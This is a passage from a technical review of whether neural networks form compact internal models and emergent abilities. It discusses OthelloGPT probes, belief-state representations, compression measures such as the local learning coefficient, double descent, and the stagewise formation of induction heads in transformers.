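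Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss serious failures. In a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. They trained some on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and others on random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of OthelloGPT, the one trained on random games and one that Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 tournament games. A perfect score on each test is 1.

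| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Different states, share of differences recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes in Manhattan | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tournament Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The low scores had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced about a tenth of the turns with legal turns that the network had ranked last, the network trained on shortest routes went from completing 99% of its journeys to 6%. The network trained on random walks completed almost as many as before.

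Krakauer and colleagues cite this study as evidence that accurate world models are very difficult to recover. They do not mention that the OthelloGPT trained on random games, the version Nanda and colleagues studied, passed both tests almost perfectly. The version trained on tournament games has the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training data. It was trained on far fewer games, and good players avoid many legal moves, so its training data covered less of what the rules allow.

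In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can reuse its summary for a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it predicted almost perfectly, then trained it further on a small sample of the gravitational forces acting on the planets. If the network had organised orbits by mass, distance and velocity, it should have learned force from few examples, because force is a simple function of mass and distance. But its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were nonsensical and changed from one set of simulated solar systems to another.

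The 2025 study found that networks trained on Othello, after further training to report the whole board, often got squares wrong but still described a board with exactly the right legal moves. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. This grouping is enough to predict the next move, but it is coarser than the causal states because boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves two moves later.

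These findings are compatible with the successful edits to OthelloGPT. Li and colleagues changed the model's activations but not its weights, while the 2025 study changed the weights and tested what carried over to a new task. A network can use a summary for the task it was trained on without being able to apply it to others.

### Beliefs about hidden states

In Othello, the moves determine the exact position, but often an observer can only assign probabilities to the possible states. For example, a hidden Markov process moves between states the observer cannot see and emits a token at each step. The observer's belief state lists the probability that the process is in each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

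Suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After seeing 01, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 10, the observer can't tell whether the pattern is about to start again or has just produced its 0. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the token after that is always 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A good forecaster therefore has to distinguish the two cases, even though its prediction for the next token is the same in both.

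Each new token x changes the belief state η according to Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1).

Here η is a row of probabilities, and Tₓ is a table giving the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new values, and dividing by it makes them sum to 1. Some belief states, like the uncertain one after 10, occur only while the observer is still working out which hidden state the process is in. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls these transient. The belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states.

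Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in four-layer transformers trained only to predict the next token. One of the processes that generated the training data had three hidden states, so each belief consisted of three probabilities and could be plotted as a point in a triangle. The theory predicted that these points would form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal, which became gradually clearer over training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point in the centre.

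This first process is a fairly easy test, because its next-token probabilities already reflect the structure of the beliefs. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, is a harder test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full belief structure appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

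Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use these representations to update beliefs. The processes they studied were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. For a board game or ordinary language, a full list of probabilities would need more dimensions than the network has, so any representation would have to leave something out.

Later work has taken up both problems. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) cites two relevant papers. One attributes the geometric structures to constrained belief updates, and the other, also from 2026, is titled "Transformers learn factored representations". Factoring could save much space. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, but if the facts are independent, a network can store ten probabilities instead of one for each combination.

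### Present, used and sufficient

The transformers trained on hidden Markov processes clearly represent belief states, but the 2024 experiments did not show that the models use these states. The Manhattan networks represent the current intersection, but even at the same intersection, their output also depends on the turns taken to reach it.

OthelloGPT trained on random games gives the best evidence for a summary that is present, used and sufficient. Probes can read the board from the network, editing its representation of the board changes the moves it predicts, and it almost always allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same board. This last result nearly matches the screening-off formula, with the history as X, the board as V and the continuations the network allows as F. The tests don't measure how the network divides its probability among the legal moves,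 so they don't cover everything it does. Still, predicting legal Othello moves comes close to meeting Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's minimum for an emergent ability, and closer than they acknowledge.

This body of work has no comparable result for a full language model. Shai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the activations at a single position in a model trained on ordinary text contained information about several later tokens. That is consistent with the model representing belief states, but a model could also carry this information in other forms.

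In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further clues consistently in only about a fifth of cases. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The test would still be useful, because it needs only the model's answers. Looking for belief states inside a language model is much harder. Researchers would first have to calculate the correct beliefs for a passage of text, which Shai and colleagues expect to be intractable for anything as complicated as natural language.

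## How can compression inside a network be measured?

OthelloGPT's activations contain a compact summary of the game, but its weights compute that summary with a large collection of local rules, so whether the network counts as compressed depends on what one measures. Krakauer and colleagues describe compression as a reduction in a system's description size or its dimensionality, two different quantities. Studies of training mostly use three measures: the length of a description of the weights, the number of dimensions the activations effectively occupy, and the number of directions in which changing the weights affects the loss.

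### The length of a description

The minimum description length principle favours the model M that minimises

H(D | M) + C(M),

where C(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model and H(D | M) is the number it takes to write down the data D with the model's help. In addition modulo 113, for example, totals wrap round to zero at 113, as hours do on a clock. There are 12,769 possible sums and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. A model that stores the table brings H(D | M) down to zero but has a C(M) of 87,000, so it saves nothing. A short program that adds the numbers and subtracts 113 where necessary saves nearly all of it.

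Ideally, C(M) would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the model. No algorithm can compute this in general, but the size of any compressed file of the weights sets an upper limit. Trained weights also contain a lot of noise from their random starting values and the random order of the data, and noise doesn't compress. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) reduced this noise by coarse-graining the weights. They rounded the weights to a grid, dropped the weaker components of each weight matrix, and looked for the version that bzip2, an ordinary compression program, could shrink to the smallest file while the loss stayed within a fixed tolerance of the original.

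They applied the method to grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication or division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible equations. The networks soon got every training equation right but failed on the rest until much later, when their accuracy rose sharply. The networks' description length rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation, meaning penalties such as weight decay that pull the weights towards zero, stayed complex and never generalised.

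This pattern is easy to miss with a cruder compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the compressed size hardly changed during training. Rounding alone also failed to show the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) adds some support by reporting that geometric and algorithmic estimates of complexity drop together as networks grok.

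In theory, a short description also guarantees good performance on new data. With probability 1 − δ, the error on new examples is at most the training error plus

√[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity and n is the number of training examples. Twenty per cent of 12,769 equations is about 2,550, so this term is below 1, and the guarantee worth anything, only if the whole network fits into less than about a kilobyte. None of the networks came close enough for a useful guarantee. The measure thus tracks the change from memorising to generalising, but it does not explain why accuracy on new equations became perfect.

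### Effective dimensions

A network with 128 activations at each position may use only a few independent combinations of them. RankMe estimates how many. Researchers collect the activations for many inputs in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total, then

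RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equal shares give a RankMe of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2, even though all four directions are in use.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tracked RankMe in six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters as they learned eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication. RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. On the harder tasks, accuracy improved only after RankMe had begun to recover. For modular arithmetic, the lowest value was about 2 in networks of every size.

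The activations were most compressed before the network could do the task. A network that responds to nearly every input in the same way also has a low RankMe score. Low dimensionality therefore supports a claim of emergence only if there is also evidence that the remaining dimensions carry the information the task requires.

DeMoss and colleagues applied the same formula to weight matrices and found that the effective rank fell as networks generalised. This does not conflict with Billa's result, which concerns activations rather than weights. Billa's networks also had no fixed training set to memorise, because new examples were generated throughout training.

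### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Its measure of complexity is the learning coefficient, λ. Near a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

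where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. The local learning coefficient is the value of λ around one particular setting of the weights. If it is low, the volume shrinks slowly, which means that many nearby settings work almost equally well.

Take an ordinary loss with two parameters, w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Now suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right output is always zero. Its squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂². The loss is below ε wherever |w₁w₂| is below √ε, and within the square where both weights run from 0 to 1, that region has area

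√ε + ∫ (√ε / w₁) dw₁ = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε),

with the integral running from √ε to 1. Here λ = ½ and m = 2. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ makes the disc 100 times smaller but this region only about seven times smaller. By this measure, the network is as simple as an ordinary model with one parameter, because once either weight is zero the other can take any value.

The coefficient λ works roughly like a count of the parameters in use. Each ordinary parameter adds ½, an unused one adds nothing, and one whose effect on the loss grows with the fourth power adds ¼. The coefficient does not measure how steep the valley around a minimum is. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that a loss of aw₁² + bw₂² has the same λ for any positive a and b.

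The theory also predicts sudden changes. In Bayesian statistics, a region of weight settings has a free energy, and the lower it is, the more probable the region is given n examples. Up to smaller terms, the free energy is

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at the region's minimum. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ that is 10 lower. The simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 9,100, where 0.01n equals 10 log n. Beyond that, the more accurate one quickly takes over.

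This switch makes the model more complex, so a phase transition in singular learning theory is not necessarily a compression. Gradient descent also does not follow Bayesian probabilities. Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy, though they cite earlier work in which small networks jumped between solutions under both gradient descent and Bayesian updating.

### Stages in a transformer's training

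No one can compute λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it. They add random noise to a checkpoint's weights while pulling them back towards their original values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a new stage wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model at the same times.

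| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and promote what followed it |

The researchers drew the stage boundaries without using any knowledge of circuits, so the four matches are impressive even though a fifth stage showed no significant change. Other training runs divided into similar stages. The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the previous-token heads were forming, so at least one new structure developed while the model was becoming simpler.

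A second transformer lost some ability as it became simpler. It had to infer a linear rule from input-output pairs in its prompt, and could do so reliably by step 40,000. From then until step 320,000, the coefficient fell markedly, and the network kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalisation layer had gone to zero, which Hoogland and colleagues suspect explains part of the coefficient's fall. The network had become simpler by specialising in its training data, which is nearly the opposite of what Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell mean by generalisation.

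### Linking the coefficient to compression

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected the coefficient to description length. They proved that, under certain conditions, there is a way of encoding n examples that exceeds the ideal length by about

λ log n,

again ignoring smaller terms. For an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the classical result. The extra length is essentially the cost of specifying the model precisely enough, and a model with a low λ needs less precision.

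The same reasoning predicts how coarsely one can round a network's weights: if the loss may rise by at most ε, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by finding the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the required precision rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

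That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coefficient and the required precision both rose during training, and two quantities that rise steadily will correlate even if they are barely related. Plotting precision against training steps gave similar curves. Results for other kinds of compression were weaker. When the researchers simplified the weight matrices, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its coefficient kept rising, and the results for random noise depended on how they scaled the noise. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to the settings of the estimation procedure and may be systematically wrong.

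Pythia models became less compressible through most of training, while they were getting better at predicting text. They could still have learned compact internal rules, because the growing number of facts they memorised could hide a simplification in one circuit. The complexity of a whole model is therefore a poor test of whether a particular ability is emergent. Measuring λ for single components or for selected kinds of text, as later work has done, is more promising.

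The measures also differ in timing. In the smallest of Billa's networks, RankMe reached its low point before the hard abilities appeared, but the local learning coefficient showed no distinct change beforehand.

### Does a fall show more than regularisation?

Weight decay pushes networks towards simplicity, so a fall in complexity might show only that the penalty is working. This is true almost by definition if the weights are encoded using fixed Gaussian distributions. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) notes that, with this encoding, a model's description length reduces to a penalty on its squared weights. A network under weight decay would then get "simpler" by shrinking its weights, whether or not it had learned a rule.

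In their study of grokking, DeMoss and colleagues measured the size of the networks' compressed files rather than the size of the weights, which can be small and still hold a lot of detail. One of their training methods penalised effective rank directly, so a fall in rank was expected there, but rank also fell under other regularisation. Most important, the networks kept their perfect scores on the training equations as their compressed files shrank, and they began to answer new equations at about the same time. The most likely explanation is that regularisation pushed the networks to replace stored answers with a rule.

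But you can't tell from a file size what the rule is, so file size alone can't establish an effective theory. Establishing one requires probes and edits like those researchers used on OthelloGPT. The transformer that became worse on large inputs shows why this extra step matters.

### Double descent

Double descent can look like a good example of reorganisation. As a network gets bigger, its error on new data falls, then rises, then falls again. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

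A straight line has two parameters, so it is at the threshold when there are two data points. Suppose the true value is always zero, but the measurements at x = 1.0 and x = 1.1 are off by +0.1 and −0.1. The only line through both points has a slope of −2 and predicts −1.9 at x = 2, an error 19 times as large as either measurement error. With more parameters than points, many curves fit perfectly, and a fitting procedure biased toward small weights can yield a flatter one.

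Krakauer and colleagues reject double descent as evidence of emergence because linear and polynomial regression also show it under suitable conditions. The shape of the curve depends on how one penalises or counts complexity on each side of the threshold, and on whether the training examples vary in the same ways as the test examples. Theory supports their point that simple regression can show double descent. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes a proof that, with noisy data, the error of plain linear regression grows without limit as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples. In *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*, Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of double descent that applies to prediction from samples in general.

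*Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) proposes that networks first fit their data quickly and then go through a slower phase of compression, or coarse-graining, which would account for both grokking and double descent. That may be right for some deep networks. But double descent also occurs in linear regression, which has no hidden layers where a new representation could form, so the error curve alone can't be evidence that one has formed.

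### The change in weight spectra

Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard studied the convolutional network that Krakauer and colleagues accept as a case of emergence. The peak of double descent coincided with a change in the covariance spectrum of the network's weights, from exponential to scale-free. This spectrum lists how much the weights vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, from the largest variation to the smallest.

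An exponential spectrum has a characteristic size, which is the number of places over which its values fall by a factor of e. If that number is 10, the 100th value is about 8,000 times smaller than the 10th, and the directions far down the list hardly matter. In a scale-free spectrum, the values follow a power law, such as 1/k for the kth value. For 1/k, the 100th value is only 10 times smaller than the 10th, and no place on the list marks where the important directions end.

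Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that this change gives the network a new set of bases for its task. This is consistent with their rejection of double descent, since the evidence here concerns the network's weights as well as its error curve.

However, they cite the work as "2025, in prep", and no published version appears to exist as of December 2026, so others cannot yet check the evidence. The closest published work is *A rainbow in deep network black boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023), which reduced trained weights to summary statistics and used those statistics to generate new networks that performed equally well. The individual weights therefore matter little once the summary is known, but the summary does not identify the variables the network computes with. A follow-up, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), finds that convolutional networks typically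 share a preferred way of encoding data in their weights.

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* found that, in a network 128 units wide, only the exponential part of the spectrum contributed to accuracy, and that this part had about 30 dimensions. The unpublished result seems to conflict with this, because it associates better performance with the loss of an exponential spectrum. The two findings could both be true of different networks, but the difference still needs an explanation.

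Some theoretical work connects power laws with learning. In the random-matrix model of *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), more structure produces spectra with heavier tails. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives a link between power-law spectra and generalisation in simple networks, where the outcome depends on the amount of data and the strength of weight decay. On that account, a real change in the spectrum could still result from ordinary regularised learning.

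A power law may also come from the data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have a power-law spectrum before any network processes them. It also reports that the estimated slope depends on which part of the spectrum is fitted. Guth and Ménard would need to show that their scale-free spectrum does not simply reproduce the spectrum of their images.

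Even if the result holds up, it would be an odd example of compression. With 1,000 directions, the effective rank is about 27 for the exponential spectrum above and about 180 for the 1/k spectrum, so by this measure the network that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell accept as emergent would have moved to a representation with more effective dimensions.

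## What changes inside a transformer when induction heads form?

When induction heads form, a transformer gains a circuit that can continue any sequence of tokens that has already occurred in the same text. Researchers know both the rule this circuit follows and the components that carry it out, and they can score those components at every checkpoint. Compression measures, by contrast, don't reveal what rule a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeatedly uses induction heads as a case study for features, circuits and learning dynamics.

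### How the circuit works

An attention head computes a list of numbers, called a query, at the current position and another list, called a key, at every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more the head draws on that key's position.

Suppose the text so far is A B ... A, where A might be "Mrs" and B "Dursley". The circuit predicts B as follows:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and copies A's identity across. The activations there now encode both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A".
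2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query for A. Its keys carry the information about preceding tokens, so the best match is the position of B.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the probability that the model gives to B.

The rule works for any A and B. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and the circuit does not have to store any of them.

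An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this, because B's position initially contains no information about A. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues presume in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) that neither the previous-token head nor the induction head lowers the loss on its own. Without an induction head, nothing later in the circuit uses the information that the previous-token head records. Without a previous-token head, a query for "Mrs" can match only other copies of "Mrs", and copying one would produce "Mrs Mrs".

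### A sudden change early in training

In the founding study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they showed each model a sequence of random tokens twice. Random tokens don't follow the patterns of ordinary language, so a head that attends to the right token during the repeat and raises its probability must be using the earlier copy.

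They also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in the prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Their score was the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then barely changed. A score of 0.4 means that the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50, compared with about 1.16 times for a score of 0.15.

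Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall training loss also fell more steeply for a short stretch there, making the only bump in the whole curve. This is unusual because the loss averages over so many kinds of token that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely affect it. The change is sudden only relative to the whole of training. The window covers 1–2% of training for the large models, but it is as long as all the training before it.

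The circuit also explains a new mistake. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A description of a network has stronger support if it correctly predicts a new error than if it predicts only successes.

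### From correlation to cause

Two things that happen at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened in two ways. Their first intervention changed the architecture. One-layer transformers never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning hardly improved. The researchers gave each head a way to blend every key with the key before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

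where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. The key at B now contains some of A, so a single layer can do the matching. With this change, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models did so earlier than before.

The second intervention was ablation, which means switching off a head in a trained model. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared without the induction heads. The evidence is weaker for models that also have MLP layers, standard components that process each position separately. In those models, in-context learning could come from attention and MLP layers working together, and an ablation can't easily separate the contributions. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models at all. They graded their own evidence this way:

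| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so for those models it is weaker evidence that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. The paper also raises the possibility that models learn to combine heads across layers in general during this window. Induction heads would then be one of several circuits that form at that point, and the others might account for much of the improvement.

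The most intriguing evidence from large models comes from a few heads that passed the random-token test and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language. Another handled lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Such heads could support a broad range of in-context learning, but a few hand-picked examples can't show how much they contribute.

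Ablation can also understate what a head does. Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer network in which several heads learned the same job. Removing any one of them except the strongest had almost no effect, so a researcher who removed one head at a time would have concluded that most of them did nothing. Yet the network was still right about 98% of the time without the strongest head, roughly as often as with the strongest head alone.

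### Why gradual learning can produce a jump

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so a jump needs an explanation. Singh and colleagues offer a toy model in which the output depends on a product of learned parts. In its simplest form, there are three strengths, a, b and c, whose product should be 1, and training reduces the loss ½(1 − abc)². The strength a then grows at the rate

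bc(1 − abc),

and likewise for b and c. If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because the other two are so weak. They take about 8 units of time to reach 0.5, when the product is still only 0.125. In another 1.4 units they reach 0.9, and the product reaches 0.73. If an experimenter fixes b and c at 1 from the start, a climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units with no plateau.

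Singh and colleagues tested whether the induction circuit works like this by training small networks on a labelling task. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so memorising them didn't help. The networks got stuck at 50% accuracy, guessing between the two labels in the prompt, before suddenly improving to 99.99%.

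The researchers then repeated the training while supplying parts of the circuit, a technique they call clamping. The jump remained when they supplied perfect attention to the previous token. It became sharper when they supplied everything the first layer does, lasting about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. But the loss fell smoothly from the start when the model had to learn only copying, and almost smoothly when it had to learn only matching. They conclude that three parts interact: passing on the previous token, matching and copying.

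This account also predicts what should delay the jump. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of character, and copying took longer when there were more labels. Neither change slowed the learning of the other step. Researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, puts more weight on how attention is calculated. Heads turn matching scores into proportions with an exponential function. If a head can attend to 16 positions and gives one of them a score of β and the rest 0, that position receives a share of

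e^β / (e^β + 15).

Raising β from 0 to 2, 4 and 6 increases the attention share from 6% to 33%, 78% and 96%, so the share rises fastest in the middle. In an induction circuit, the score in the induction head's exponential depends on the previous-token head's attention share. Reddy traces the jump to three nested scores of this kind, which the network learns in sequence. The nesting creates cliffs in the loss, where a small change in the weights brings a large improvement.

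### Partial solutions

The networks in these experiments learned a partial solution before they formed the circuit. Reddy's networks chose among 32 labels, eight of which appeared in the prompt, and they first learned to guess one of those eight, which raised their accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. The jump to the full solution does not seem to depend on this step, even though guessing this way involves attending to the labels. The jump still occurred when Reddy built a minimal model whose induction head could not favour labels as a group.

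A partial solution can even hinder learning of the full one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Each sequence had its own random transition probabilities, which the network had to estimate from the tokens so far. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and token 1 has appeared six times so far and was followed by token 2 four times. The best estimate of the probability that token 2 will come next after token 1 is (4 + 1)/(6 + 3), or 5/9.

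The transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained first treated all tokens as equally likely. They then learned to count how often each token occurred, and stayed near that solution for a long time before switching rapidly to counting pairs. By then they had formed induction heads that used all earlier occurrences of the current token. When trained on sequences where counting single tokens didn't help, the transformers learned to count pairs much faster, and they did better even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

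Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer model, in which the training signal for the first layer depends on how close the second layer is to its final form. They predicted that, on the way to the right solution, the first layer would develop a useless bias towards looking back three or five tokens as well as one. They found the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the loss dropped, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures how the circuit forms.

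These accounts are compatible, and in all of them progress on one part of the circuit depends on the others. This dependence is why the metric objection does not apply here. Exact-match scoring can produce a jump by multiplying per-token probabilities after the network has computed them. In an induction circuit, the effects of the parts multiply inside the network, so even a continuous measure such as the loss drops suddenly.

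### Nineteen numbers, of which three matter

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in an idealised setting, where a two-layer transformer has to look up the label of an item in a list. If items and labels are vectors of length D, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers determine all the weights throughout training, however large D is.

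Only three of the 19 become large, and together they make up the induction circuit. One controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, another controls how strongly the final item attends to the label that has stored a matching item, and the third controls how strongly the network outputs the label it has found. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in much the same way, but slightly sooner. They also proved that the three always grow in the same order, and that the time the circuit takes to form increases with the square of the list's length.

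This is close to an effective theory of how the circuit forms, since the three numbers describe its growth without reference to the individual weights. However, some of that simplicity comes from the assumptions. The weights start at exactly zero, each training step averages over all possible data, and rotating the data doesn't change its distribution. The network also keeps each layer's output separate, whereas a normal transformer adds them together. With so much symmetry, most of the weights cannot become different from one another. Still, when Muşat and colleagues trained a more ordinary two-layer transformer, the same three patterns dominated its weights, with some noise.

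### The circuit in language models

A sudden change could also come from the data, if the model happened to train on especially useful text at the right moment. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sample strengthened a model's induction heads. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of gibberish like "AczgAczgAczg". When they retrained the models without the top samples, which were at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner, while removing or duplicating random samples made no difference.

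But the influential samples were spread evenly over the stretch of training that Chen and colleagues examined, rather than clustered around the jump. The researchers also replaced the influential samples from the 100 steps in which the heads were forming, about 3 billion tokens into training, with influential samples from earlier or later. These replacements consistently worked better than random ones. The heads grew somewhat stronger even with 95% of the samples in that window masked. These results fit the interacting-parts explanation, in which steady pressure from the data has little visible effect until the parts are strong enough to help one another.

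In larger models, the jump may not be part of a single reorganisation of the whole network. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. It covered three models that use about a billion parameters for each token. In one, OLMo, induction circuits were present by 23 billion training tokens, but sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion, about 11 times as many. In another, OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion, about 21 times as many.

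The size of the gap depends on how many heads must be sinks before the change counts. In OLMoE, a tenth of the heads were already sinks by 41 billion tokens, only twice the figure for induction. The induction circuit may have formed well before that figure, however, because the earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. The OLMo result is more solid, because sinks rose from 7% to 70% of heads between 117 and 264 billion tokens. In Pythia, induction heads and the first sinks appeared between the same two checkpoints, so their order is unknown. At least in OLMo, then, there were two separate changes in how the network uses attention. This doesn't rule out Olsson and colleagues' worry that other circuits form alongside induction heads, since they weren't thinking of circuits like sinks.

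Xu also found that the heads in the circuit change during training. In each model, the early and final induction circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads. OLMo's circuit gained heads without losing any, but the two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had almost completely stopped showing the induction pattern by the end of training. The network still continues repeated sequences as the heads responsible change. This supports describing the change at the level of the circuit, because a list of heads would soon be out of date.

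### In-context learning without much copying

Olsson and colleagues' broadest hypothesis was that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the related claim that other kinds of in-context learning depend on the sudden formation of induction circuits to develop. They trained a billion-parameter model but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could predict, meaning any token that completes a token pair already seen in the text. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data.

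The training suppressed copying without removing it. In an ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 80% at some point during training on attending to the right token in a repeated random sequence. Only one head in the new model did, and it developed gradually. After 5,000 steps, the new model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13% of the time, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, also scored 94%, so the drop in copying came from which tokens were left out.

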